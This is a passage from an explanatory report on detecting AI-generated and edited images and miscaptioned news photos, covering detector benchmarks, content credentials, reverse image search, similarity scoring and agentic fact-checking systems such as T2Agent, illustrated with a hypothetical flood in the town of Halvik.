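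Results are similar for pictures from social media. Chrysidis and colleagues took 10,866 images from X posts made between 2023 and 2025 that their labelling had classified as AI-generated, added an equal number of miscaptioned real photographs, and ran three ready-made detectors on them. Accuracy was 58% to 62%. One detector, RINE, caught 74.7% of the generated pictures from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. The rate of false alarms on real photographs stayed roughly level, so the decline came from missed fakes.

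### Compressed and resized files

Pictures on social networks have usually lost some of their original information. JPEG compression discards fine detail and shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so both damage the small-scale patterns that many detectors measure. *RA-Det* (2026) finds that compression and blur reduce UnivFD's accuracy less than that of two detectors of local pixel patterns.

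*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) shows how much compression alone lowers detection accuracy. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent on 20 groups of generated pictures. Lower quality means stronger compression, and CuRe is the method the paper introduces.

| JPEG quality | UnivFD | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.7 | 85.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
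| 70 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 85.8 | 92.7 |
| 50 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 81.9 | 91.7 |
| 30 | 64.8 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 90.4 |

CuRe seems to have overcome the problem, and another new method comes close. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an average of 92.1% over 14 kinds of damage, but its method falls behind its rivals when a picture is shrunk to half its size or JPEG quality drops below 80. But CuRe's test uses generators from 2024 or earlier, the second method's test uses GenImage, and both tests apply only one kind of damage to a picture at a time.

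Detectors do much worse on a harder test. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) collects 1.43 million pictures, some real and the rest made by 42 generators. It bases the generators' prompts on descriptions of the real photographs, so a detector can't succeed by noticing that the fakes have different subjects. The test pictures then go through chains of one to five operations, including blur, repeated compression and watermarking.

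The main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the hardest subset after processing, the best ready-made detector scored 0.550. Training on the REALIS material raised the best score to 0.752. RINE, which scored 0.973 on GenImage, scored 0.443 here.

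Repeated compression made the specialised detectors miss more fakes, while compression by neural networks mainly made them flag more real photographs as fake. This matters for newsrooms because a genuine picture from a resident of Halvik may have passed through two messaging apps before reaching an editor.

Part of the accuracy that detectors lose on unfamiliar generators is easier to recover. A detector gives each picture a score and calls it fake if the score is above a fixed threshold. With an unfamiliar generator, all the scores may shift down while the fakes still score higher than the real pictures. One detector that Gushchin and colleagues tested had a ROC-AUC of about 0.92 on a recent generator but caught only 35% of its pictures at the default threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that recalibration raised the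 average accuracy of a detector called Effort from 79.4% to 89.5% with labelled examples, and to 85.1% without them. Recalibration can't do much when the ROC-AUC is 0.55, because the scores barely separate fake pictures from real ones.

### Locating an edit

Some programs mark the edited region instead of classifying the picture as a whole. They estimate the probability that each pixel was edited, and the pixels above a threshold, usually 0.5, form a *mask*. Researchers compare the mask with the true edited region using *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the forged part of the Halvik bridge covers 1,000 pixels, and a program marks 1,000 pixels, 400 of them in the forged part. The two regions together cover 1,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/1,600, or 0.25.

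AI editing has made the task harder. In the older technique, *inpainting*, the user marks an area and a generator fills it, which leaves a boundary between old and new material. Newer editors need only an instruction such as "make the bridge collapse". For *LocateEdit-Bench*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) made 231,000 pictures with four such editors and trained programs to find the changed objects. The best was SegFormer, a general program for outlining objects, which reached an average IoU of 0.77 and slightly outperformed the specialised forensic programs. This may be because edited regions, on average, differ visibly from their surroundings. In pictures from one of the editors, Wu and colleagues found that the edited areas were darker and less colourful.

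Those programs had trained on pictures from the same four editors. *Bridging the Micro–Macro Gap* (2026) reports lower figures across several generators. Its own method averaged an IoU of 0.50, and older methods' scores dropped clearly on generators newer than their training data. Scores were lower still when Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, tested nine public programs without retraining them. None averaged more than 0.29 on any of three sets of photographs.

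Zhuang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether plausible edits are harder to find. They had an AI editor replace the same object in the same photograph twice, once with something that fits the scene and once with something absurd. In one pair, a program called ObjectFormer had an IoU of 0.876 for the absurd replacement and 0.446 for the plausible one. Average IoU was lower for plausible edits in 26 of 27 comparisons across nine programs and three sets. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how strongly the pixels had changed and how large the edited region was.

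The gap is often small in absolute terms (0.273 against 0.288 for the best program), and some of the reference masks must be wrong because another program estimated the "true" regions. Still, the gap's direction is consistent. Programs that are supposed to measure traces of editing seem to rely partly on whether something looks odd, and a broken bridge doesn't look odd after a severe flood.

### Checking what the picture shows

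A vision-language model can instead look for content that contradicts physics or known fact, as in the picture check of MMD-Agent. The absurd replacements made by Zhuang and colleagues are useful examples of what physics and common sense can rule out, such as a mug made of liquid, a cat with an extra head, a book that passes through a solid shelf, and a hand that goes through the handle of a cup.

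Checking a photograph against known facts requires information from outside the picture, as with the broken bridge in Halvik. Chrysidis and colleagues describe an X user who refuted a generated picture by comparing the building in it with satellite images of the place it supposedly showed.

Models have also missed oddities that were in plain view. In the error analysis for MMFakeBench, Liu and colleagues describe edited photographs of Donald Trump with a swollen neck or distorted facial features. All four models they examined, including GPT-4V, missed the distortions and focused on more prominent things such as his expression and gestures. GPT-4V caught fewer than half of the Photoshopped pictures and fewer than half of the generated ones. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and their scores are out of date, but any system that summarises a scene before judging it could plausibly fail in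 the same way, because a summary such as "a man speaks angrily at a rally" leaves out the swollen neck.

Newer models do slightly better than forensic detectors on the pictures from X. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemma 3 27B both got about 70% right, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast got 65.5%. In *REALIS*, processing hurt vision-language models too. Their median ROC-AUC fell from 0.625 to 0.538. For every group of operations, they raised more false alarms and missed fewer fakes, which suggests that they treated damage as a sign that a picture was artificial.

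Forensic detectors and vision-language models fail on different pictures. Chrysidis and colleagues show a generated image of the pope with a rainbow flag that all three forensic detectors classified as real. All three vision-language models classified it as fake, probably because the scene is so unlikely. The forensic detectors correctly classified a generated picture of Joe Biden as fake, but the models classified it as real. Nothing in that scene is implausible unless the viewer recognises him. Most systems of both kinds failed on a picture that resembled an old, worn photograph.

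At these error rates, an alarm from one program is weak evidence. GPT-5-mini, which had the fewest false alarms in the X test, caught 55% of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. If 100 of 1,000 pictures on a platform are generated, it would flag 55 of those and about 136 real ones, so more than 70% of its alarms would be wrong.

### Does a detector's output improve the verdict?

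Many fact-checking systems nevertheless include a forensic detector. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether that helps by comparing detectors that receive only the picture, a fact-checking system that gathers outside evidence, and the same system with a detector's output added.

The fact-checking system works in two stages. In the first, a language model investigates the text and the picture separately, choosing among tools such as web search, image analysis and the recognition of names and dates. It explores several sequences of steps as branches of a tree and scores each branch:

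value = λ × utility + (1 − λ) × confidence

Utility is higher when a search makes progress, uses varied tools, avoids repetition and is coherent. Confidence is another model's rating of how strong the evidence is, and λ sets the balance between the two. The search ends early when utility multiplied by confidence passes a threshold, so high confidence is not enough to end a careless search. In the second stage, one model generates arguments that the item is false and another that it is true. Arguments that only reuse old evidence count for less. A third model decides based on the debate.

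The combined version adds the detector's verdict ("real" or "fake") and its confidence to the evidence used in both stages. Sagar and colleagues ran these experiments on the test set of MMFakeBench and the validation set of DGM4, the collection of swapped faces and altered captions. The F1 scores in the table appear to be averages over the two classes.

| System | MMFakeBench accuracy | MMFakeBench F1 | DGM4 accuracy | DGM4 F1 |
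|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMNet | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| BNext-M | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| NPR | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| FatFormer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ProDet | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fact-checking with a detector | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking alone | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The detector lowered the F1 of the verdicts by 0.07 on MMFakeBench and 0.04 on DGM4. Both kinds of error increased on MMFakeBench. Sagar and colleagues describe a failure in which a face swap was so smooth that the detector classified the picture as real with high confidence. The system then stopped examining the picture early, both debaters cited the detector, and the judge accepted the item. In another case the detector helped by correctly flagging an obviously synthetic picture.

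The rows for the detectors alone are hard to interpret. FatFormer's recall, averaged over the two classes, is 0.53. If 70% of the items were false, as in MMFakeBench, that recall would limit accuracy to about 0.72, but the table lists 0.79. The detectors' figures are consistent with a test in which at least three quarters of the items belong to one class, while the two fact-checking rows are consistent with a more even mix. The comparison between the two fact-checking systems is therefore the more reliable part of the study.

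Sagar and colleagues conclude that traces in the pixels don't reliably help to verify a claim. They argue that the detector judges only whether the picture is genuine, and the system wrongly takes a genuine picture as evidence that the item is true. This is convincing for out-of-context photographs, which are genuine, but it explains less about MMFakeBench's generated pictures. About 2,500 of the benchmark's 7,700 false items have a fully AI-generated picture, while its real items come from collections of ordinary photographs, so an accurate detector would have given the system valuable evidence. The five detectors were not accurate, and Sagar and colleagues don't say which one the combined system used. The results are good evidence against adding a weak detector, but they don't show whether a strong one would help if the system treated its "fake" verdicts as a reason to investigate and ignored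 its "real" verdicts.

### Content credentials

All the methods so far try to reconstruct a picture's history from the picture itself. *Content credentials* record the history as it happens. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. It works roughly as follows:

1. A camera or program writes a record about the file, for example which device took the photograph and when, or that an AI generator made the picture.
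2. It calculates a *hash* of the image data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key, and a certificate identifies the owner of the key.
4. If a program that supports the standard later edits the picture, it adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature. A valid result proves that the data haven't changed since signing and that the holder of a particular key signed the record. If a resident's phone signed the Halvik photograph on Wednesday morning and the record lists no edits, a forger can't alter that file to show a broken bridge without invalidating the signature.

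The signature doesn't prove that the scene was honest. A camera will sign a photograph of two actors staging a rescue, or of a generated picture on a good screen. The record can also be wrong if the device is flawed. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that the Z6III camera could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken, and it later revoked the certificates. A valid credential that names an AI generator is good evidence of the picture's origin, but it doesn't show whether the picture misleads anyone, as with the labelled drawing of the flood wall.

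Adoption of content credentials was uneven at the end of 2025. Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added support to some professional models. Google's Pixel 10 phones, from 2025, attach credentials to photographs taken with their camera app, and OpenAI and Adobe attach them to pictures from their generators. Most cameras and phones in use still don't attach them, and neither do many open generators. Social networks and messaging apps often remove the credentials when they process an upload, and taking a screenshot removes them too. An invisible watermark such as SynthID is harder to lose because it is in the pixels, but only pictures from companies that use it have one.

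A missing credential is almost no evidence of forgery when few genuine photographs have one. Suppose that 10% of the pictures a newsroom receives are forged, that none of the forgeries have credentials from a camera, and that 2% of the genuine photographs do. A picture without credentials then has a 10.2% chance of being forged, compared with 10% for any picture. If 90% of genuine photographs arrived with their credentials intact, the chance would be about 53%.

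## How is a real photograph with the wrong caption caught?

The Halvik report uses a picture of another town's flood. Its text is true and the photograph is unedited, so it passes the text and picture checks, and only the pairing check can catch it.

Checking whether a photograph belongs with its caption is difficult because people who borrow a photograph choose one that fits. For example, a borrowed picture of a flood may show brown water in a main street, just as a genuine one would. A detector can compare the text with the picture or try to find out where the picture came from.

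### Making convincing mismatches

Most research on this problem uses image-caption pairs made by software. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) pairs real captions from VisualNews with real photographs from different stories. Random photographs would have been too easy to spot. Given a news caption, its original photograph and four random ones, CLIP picked the original 97.4% of the time.

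They therefore searched for wrong pictures that resemble the right one, using four methods:

- CLIP looks for the picture that best fits the caption. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the tsunami, it found a flood in New York.
- CLIP looks for the most similar caption from another story and takes its picture. The Fukushima caption got a photograph of the president of a Japanese company.
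- The software looks for a picture of the person named in the caption, but on a different occasion. A caption about Angela Merkel got a photograph of her at a summit.
- A model trained to recognise types of places looks for a similar scene. The Fukushima caption got a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed.

The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart. Their captions could not share any names, except in the method that matches people. These rules make it unlikely that a "wrong" picture actually fits the caption. Each caption also appears twice, once with its own picture and once with a wrong one, so a detector cannot identify the mismatches from the text alone.

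Luo and colleagues then made the task harder for CLIP in particular by discarding the least convincing mismatches until CLIP rated the wrong picture at least as high as the right one in half of those that remained. When that version of CLIP has to choose between the two pictures for a caption, it therefore picks the right one exactly half the time.

The mismatched pairs fooled people too. Five workers looked at each of 200 pairs without a search engine. They accepted 96.2% of the true pairs but recognised only 35.0% of the mismatches. They were asked only whether the picture *could* belong to the caption, so the low figure partly reflects how generously people read a caption. All five workers missed 31 of the 100 mismatches. Luo and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of those could be caught with more knowledge, such as who the person in the picture was.

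Some of the remaining cases may be unsolvable, because the photos in honest news often match the text only loosely. A genuine report on a rally may name two politicians and show only one, so the absence of a named person from the photo is weak evidence that the caption is wrong.

### How similarity scoring works

CLIP turns a text into a list of numbers and a picture into another list of the same length. During training, it learned to produce similar lists for texts and pictures that belong together. The usual measure of how close two lists are is *cosine similarity*:

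similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

CLIP's lists have 512 or 768 numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. This example uses invented lists of three numbers, which stand for water, streets and anything else. The caption "The river Senn flooded the town of Halvik" becomes (4, 3, 0), which has length 5.

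| Picture | Water | Streets | Anything else | Similarity to the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Halvik flood, with the stone bridge | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| Another town's flood | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| Market day in Halvik | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9/25 = 0.36 |

A detector that rejects every pair scoring below 0.5 would reject the market photo and accept both flood photos. It would even score the wrong flood photo higher, because the right one also shows a bridge that the caption doesn't mention. None of the numbers represents Tuesday or Halvik. CLIP may recognise a famous face or landmark, but not an ordinary street in a small town.

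Ai and colleagues define the inconsistency between text and picture as 1 minus their similarity, which would be 0.27 for the genuine Halvik picture and 0.07 for the borrowed one. They warn against relying on this score alone. Models like CLIP are weak at negation, spatial relations and matching properties to objects, so a false item can be coherent on the surface and get a low inconsistency score.

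### Tracing a photograph to its origin

A fact-checker who doubts a photograph usually starts with a reverse image search. The search engine reduces the picture to a compact description and looks for similar descriptions in its index. One example is a *perceptual hash*, a short code that stays almost the same when someone resizes or compresses the file. (The hash in a content credential, by contrast, is meant to reveal any change to the file.) The engine returns copies of the picture and the pages they appear on.

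| Question | What the search might find for the borrowed picture | What it tells the editor |
|---|---|---|
| When? | A page from three years ago with the same picture | It can't show Tuesday's flood |
| Where? | A caption that names another town | The place is wrong as well |
| Who? | The name of a photographer or news agency | Whom to ask |
| First use? | The oldest copy, in a local newspaper | Which caption is probably closest to the event |

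The date is often the most useful thing to find, because one reliable copy from before the event is enough to show that the photograph doesn't depict it. Nicholas used this method to show that the landslide clip from Atami, Japan, had nothing to do with Nepal. But the oldest copy a search finds gives only the latest possible date for the photograph, which may be much older. The date also can't distinguish between two floods in the same week.

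*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) illustrates which evidence can expose a wrong caption, using an aerial photograph of a flood and an invented caption that places it in "City A" in 2025. The archive record shows the caption is wrong, because Japan's mapping agency took the photograph over the town of Mabi on July 9, 2018. A news report confirming a flood in City A doesn't help, because it isn't about this picture. Ni also warns that ten pages with the same caption may all have copied it from one source, and that old timestamps may be missing or wrong.

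A search that finds no earlier copy proves much less than one that does. The photograph may be new, or its earlier copies may be on private accounts or on pages that the search engine has not indexed. A picture regenerated with AI also has no exact earlier copy, as in the DriftBench experiments. *NewsRECON* (2026) instead retrieves news articles to find a picture's context.

### Automating the search

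Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, turned this into an automatic check that works in both directions:

1. A program runs a reverse image search and collects the captions and titles from up to 20 pages that show the picture. It also collects names that Google associates with the picture.
2. It searches for the caption and collects up to ten pictures.
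3. A trained network, the Consistency-Checking Network (CCN), compares the caption with the texts from step 1 and the picture with the pictures from step 2.
4. CLIP compares the caption with the picture directly, and a classifier combines all the results.

For the borrowed Halvik photograph, the first step should return captions about a flood in another town. The second step should return photographs of Halvik, some probably showing the stone bridge.

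CCN classified 84.7% of the NewsCLIPpings test pairs correctly, compared with 66.1% for CLIP without any evidence. Half of the pairs are mismatches, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracy of an early version of CCN fell from 73.5% to 57.4% without the text evidence and to 62.5% without the image evidence.

People also benefited from the evidence. Eight workers who saw the same search results as CCN got 81.0% of 100 pairs right on average, and CCN got 80%. The workers recognised 79.5% of the mismatches, compared with the 35.0% that Luo and colleagues had measured without evidence. The two studies used different pairs and workers, but that can hardly explain a gap of 44 points. About 12% of the pairs remained hard to verify, sometimes because the reverse search had not found the picture.

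CCN uses everything the search returns, although much of it is irrelevant. *RED-DOT* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) first ranks the texts it finds by similarity to the caption and the pictures by similarity to the photograph. During training, it also receives evidence from a similar but different item and learns to label it irrelevant. Adding evidence beyond the top-ranked text and picture lowered accuracy. RED-DOT reached 90.3% on NewsCLIPpings.

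These systems give a verdict without a reason. *SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) also explains its verdict. It is built on InstructBLIP, a general vision-language model, which Qi and colleagues trained further in two stages. The first taught the model to use names, because it tended to write "man" where a news caption would write "Donald Trump". The second needed examples of mismatches with explanations, and no such collection existed, so they had GPT-4 write 35,536 of them from text alone. GPT-4 compared the caption of each mismatched pair with the photograph's original caption and described the difference as if it could see the picture.

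SNIFFER checks the caption against the picture and against the text of pages where the picture has appeared. Its language component then weighs the two results and writes a verdict with an explanation. SNIFFER scored 88.4%. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries that uses a chatbot based on SNIFFER, reports that the untrained InstructBLIP scored 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

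A general chatbot can notice that a caption names the wrong person and still misidentify who is in the photograph. In one of SNIFFER's published examples, the photograph shows Harry Thomas Jr, but the caption names other people. InstructBLIP and GPT-4V both noticed the error but then identified him as someone else named in the caption. SNIFFER named him correctly.

Qi and colleagues argue that weak face recognition is only part of the problem. Close-ups of a politician speaking look much the same from one event to the next, so often nothing in the picture identifies the event, and a chatbot that answers without searching has to guess which one it was.

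The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but search is still needed. *Multi-Agent System for Orchestrating Retrieval and Multimodal Reasoning in Cloud Environments* (2026) describes OR²-MAS, a system that searches and reasons over several rounds. It scored 92.0% on NewsCLIPpings, but without its search component it scored 67.4% and caught only 52.9% of the mismatches.

### Fact-checking or similarity?

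*Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the rise from 84.7% to more than 90% reflected steady progress in fact-checking. The team had built RED-DOT, so they were questioning their own work too.

MUSE uses the caption, the photograph, the best text found and the best picture found. CLIP gives each of the six possible pairs a similarity score. A small, conventional classifier then receives only those six scores, without any names, dates or places.

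MUSE scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, about the same as RED-DOT and better than SNIFFER. A version using a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, still did well after training on only 710 pairs, so the rule it learned must be simple.

Part of the explanation is how the benchmark was built. The true pairs come from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, which search engines index thoroughly. A search for a true pair therefore tends to return the original article or a closely related one, which matches the pair. A search for a mismatched photograph returns captions from a different story. Checking whether the search returns nearly the same thing works well for these four outlets, but poorly for a resident's photograph of Halvik that nobody has published before.

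Abdelnabi and colleagues had seen this risk. They removed evidence for true pairs if it matched the query exactly and came from the same website, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3% before other improvements restored it. They took the small drop as a sign that CCN does more than find exact matches. But their filter left in near-matches and copies on other websites, and MUSE shows how well a detector can perform using near-matches.

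The filter that Luo and colleagues had used against CLIP also failed. Papadopoulos and colleagues reached 80.7% using only the similarity between caption and photograph, without any search, probably because their version of CLIP was larger than the one that had selected the mismatches.

They then used VERITE, which separates true captions with a wrong picture from false captions with the right picture. The table shows the median similarity scores.

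| Pair | NewsCLIPpings, true | NewsCLIPpings, wrong picture | VERITE, true | VERITE, wrong picture | VERITE, false caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and photograph | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Photograph and picture found | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Caption and text found | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The wrong pictures in VERITE score lower than the true pairs, as in NewsCLIPpings, and MUSE separated them with 80.5% accuracy. The false captions score almost the same as the true ones in the first two rows. In the last row they score higher, so a rule that rewards close matches favours the false caption. Pages that a search returns for a popular rumour probably repeat or quote it.

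MUSE detected 12.4% of the false captions. Its accuracy in telling true captions from false ones was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a larger network, AITR, which uses CLIP's full lists of numbers as well as the six scores. Its accuracy was 93.3% on NewsCLIPpings and 51.8% on the false captions.

That changes how to read the results on NewsCLIPpings.

| System | Year | With evidence | Without evidence |
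|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | 2021 | 84.7% | Not reported |
| RED-DOT | 2023 | 90.3% | 81.7% |
| SNIFFER | 2024 | 88.4% | Not reported |
| MUSE | 2024 | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| AITR | 2024 | 93.3% | Not reported |
| OR²-MAS | 2026 | 92.0% | 67.4% |

The scores up to 2024 are dated, but OR²-MAS, which searches in several rounds, still scores more than a point below a 2024 network that relies heavily on similarity. Gaining another point or two on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of better fact-checking. The benchmark is still useful for testing whether a system can use evidence at all.

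The case against similarity is weaker as an argument about the photographs themselves, since an editor who finds the same picture with a caption about another town is also comparing texts. But the six scores can't show which differences matter. Two captions may be nearly identical except that one says "Halvik" and the other "Atami", yet that small difference determines whether the photograph is miscaptioned.

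### Newer systems on real posts

Ni's October 2026 study comes closest to an answer. It re-tests MUSE, AITR and SNIFFER alongside newer systems on three benchmarks. VERITE's two misleading classes count as one here. XFacta is a collection of recent real-world posts with altered pictures, mismatched captions and misleading text. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its top row is the score of a program that calls every item false.

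| System | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | XFacta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 50.0 | 66.2 | 50.0 |
| MUSE | 86.8 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| AITR | 88.2 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| SNIFFER | 87.4 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| E2LVLM | 89.4 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| TRUST-VL | 90.1 | 74.0 | 83.4 |
| SAFE-MR | 91.5 | 77.4 | 86.4 |

E2LVLM and TRUST-VL, specialised vision-language models from 2025, beat MUSE by about three points on NewsCLIPpings but by 10 to 12 on XFacta. The newer systems therefore seem to have learned something that six similarity scores don't capture, and most of that advantage doesn't show up on NewsCLIPpings. On VERITE, MUSE is barely better than the program that always answers "false", and even SAFE-MR beats that program by only 11 points.

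Ni's own system, SAFE-MR, splits a post into separate claims, links each to the evidence for and against it, and treats pages that copied one another as a single source. It then estimates separately whether the post is false and whether the evidence is sufficient to decide. If the evidence is insufficient, it gives no verdict. In the flood example, it should give no verdict when it has only the news report about City A, and label the post false once it has the archive record.

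Ni tested how much the verdicts depend on evidence by removing it step by step from 600 posts. Accuracy was 84.6% with all the evidence, 80.3% with half of the key evidence removed, and 64.3% with none. The other three systems in the test scored between 60% and 64% without evidence, so the more elaborate design gave almost no advantage in that condition.

The figures for declining to answer are less convincing. Ni reports that when SAFE-MR answers only the 80% of cases it is most sure of, its error rate is 8.5%. But averaged over all nine versions of the evidence, the system's error rate was about 22%. For both figures to hold, it would have to be wrong on about three quarters of the cases it sets aside, which is worse than guessing at random. Deciding when evidence is sufficient is also a matter of judgement, and two annotators who labelled the same 600 cases agreed on 82%. Declining to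 answer is still a sound idea for a newsroom, where "we don't know where this picture comes from" is a useful result.

### Swapped pictures and small edits

Swapping the picture replaces the whole photograph, whereas an edit may change one word or one object and leave the rest of the image and caption in agreement. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested on MMFakeBench caught fewer edited mismatches than swapped ones. This fits the VERITE results, where the false captions differed from the truth in a detail such as a date or a place.

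Liu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the dominant content of an item. In one case, all four models they examined detected that the picture showed a person giving a speech, which matched the caption, but missed the detail that didn't match. In another, a map of the image regions that influenced the answer showed that the model had focused on the person and ignored a slogan in the middle of the picture.

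Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection*, tried to solve this from inside the model. A vision-language model cuts the text into fragments and the picture into patches, and each becomes a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of processing steps, the *layers*, and each layer revises them. Most detectors use only the result of the last layer. Qian and colleagues suspected that a conflict over an object might show up in a different layer from a conflict over an event, and that averaging buries both. Their method, MLCCD, works as follows:

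1. They fine-tune a model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on labelled news and then freeze it.
2. The method compares every fragment and patch with the list from which the model is about to produce its answer, and keeps the most relevant. For pictures, it keeps 30% of the patches.
3. At each layer, it keeps the half of these that the layer has changed most.
4. It averages what remains into one list for the text (t) and one for the picture (v). The *consistency* signal consists of the product t × v and the mean of the two, and the *conflict* signal consists of the difference t − v and its size.
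5. One component chooses the four most useful layers for consistency, and a separate one chooses four for conflict. A classifier uses both signals to decide between real and fake.

The gains over the same fine-tuned model without these additions were small on three standard collections of real and fake posts: 0.3 points on Weibo, 0.9 on AMG and 1.6 on Pheme. The Pheme test has 385 posts, so 1.6 points is six posts. When Qian and colleagues used one component to select the layers for both signals, accuracy on Pheme fell to 91.7%, the same as the plain model.

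In a second, more informative experiment, Qian and colleagues took 100 photographs from real Pheme posts and used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help write an accurate description of each. They then made four false versions of each description by changing one short passage so that it conflicted with the picture over an object, the scene, the event or a claim. The table shows how many of the false versions each system labelled fake.

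| Changed detail | Fine-tuned model | MLCCD |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 23 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Scene | 23 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Event | 14 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Claim | 14 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| All | 74 of 400 (18.5%) | 169 of 400 (42.3%) |

MLCCD did this without rejecting text more readily in general. It accepted all 100 accurate descriptions, all 500 versions with harmless rewording, and 96 of the 100 original posts. The plain model accepted 97 of those posts. MLCCD caught larger edits more often, detecting 36% when the changed passage made up at most 5% of the text and 52% when it made up between 10% and 20%.

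Qian and colleagues also checked that MLCCD was using the picture by replacing each photograph with a plain grey rectangle. The gap between its suspicion scores for false descriptions and the lower ones for harmlessly reworded descriptions shrank from 4.84 to 0.96. Since the gap didn't disappear, the wording alone must help a little in identifying false descriptions.

The plain model caught only 18.5% of the captions with one wrong detail, although its accuracy on the ordinary Pheme test was almost 92%. A detector can therefore do very well on a collection of real and fake posts and still miss most captions of this kind. MLCCD did clearly better, catching 42.3%, but it still missed 231 of the 400 false captions.

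The lower scores for events and claims are to be expected, because a photograph shows objects and scenes directly but often doesn't make clear what was happening. MLCCD also doesn't search outside the item. If somebody reuses a photograph of last year's Halvik flood for this year's, the street, the water and the bridge all match the caption, so there is no conflict for any layer of the model to detect. An editor would have to find the earlier copy to catch the reuse.

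## Do systems that choose their own checks do better?

An editor who suspects that a Halvik photograph shows last year's flood goes straight to a reverse image search. MMD-Agent can't, because it makes the same three checks for every item and its only outside source is Wikipedia. Several newer systems let the model pick its next step, or repeat a step that went badly. Most of them beat MMD-Agent's fixed cascade on MMFakeBench, but the newest general models, given a single prompt, do about as well as most of them.

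The order of the checks affects MMD-Agent's accuracy. Cui and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o in three orders, and its four-class accuracy was 61.6% in the usual order (text, picture, pairing), 50.3% in the second (picture, pairing, text) and 49.7% in the third (pairing, text, picture). Both alternatives put the pairing check before the text check, so MMD-Agent probably gave the label "mismatch" to many items that had false text and an unrelated photograph. Cui and colleagues didn't test the order picture, text, pairing, which would show whether the picture check can go first without lowering accuracy.

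### Searching over sequences of tool calls

T2Agent, the system by Cui and colleagues, uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. The method tries out sequences of moves, scores where they lead and spends more effort on the promising ones. In T2Agent a move is a tool call, such as a web search or a question about the picture. The search works like this:

1. The model reads the item and estimates how likely each type of fault is. Each type becomes a branch of a tree.
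2. A formula picks the branch to work on.
3. The model writes down what it needs to know, calls a tool and reads the result. It repeats this until it reaches a conclusion or the limit on steps.
4. A language model scores the quality of the reasoning and the strength of the evidence. The average of the two scores becomes the value of the branch.
5. If the branch has found a fault with high confidence, the search ends. If it has confidently found no fault, the program closes it and works on the others.
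6. If no branch reports a confident fault, the program combines the results.

The formula in step 2 is

priority = V / (n + 1) + 2 × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

where V is the value of the branch, n the number of visits to it and N the number of visits to all branches. The first part favours branches that have gone well and the second favours neglected ones.

Suppose the model starts with values of 0.5 for a false text, 0.3 for a mismatch and 0.2 for a false picture. The search hasn't visited any branch yet, so the second part of each priority is zero and it starts with the text. A query about deaths in Halvik returns nothing useful, and the value of the text branch falls to 0.2. Its priority is now about 1.28, against 1.97 for the mismatch and 1.87 for the picture, so the search moves to the mismatch and can return to the text later. In MMD-Agent, the result of the text check would have been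 final after the same failed query.

The program may not follow the printed formula exactly. In Cui and colleagues' main example, the caption mentions the bust of Nefertiti in Berlin and the picture shows a man. After the first attempt to verify the caption fails, the search immediately returns to the text with better keywords. Under the formula, it would have tried another branch first.

The final step uses the probability of a fault that each branch reports:

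p(real) = [ (1 − p(text)) × (1 − p(picture)) × (1 − p(pairing)) ]^(1/3)

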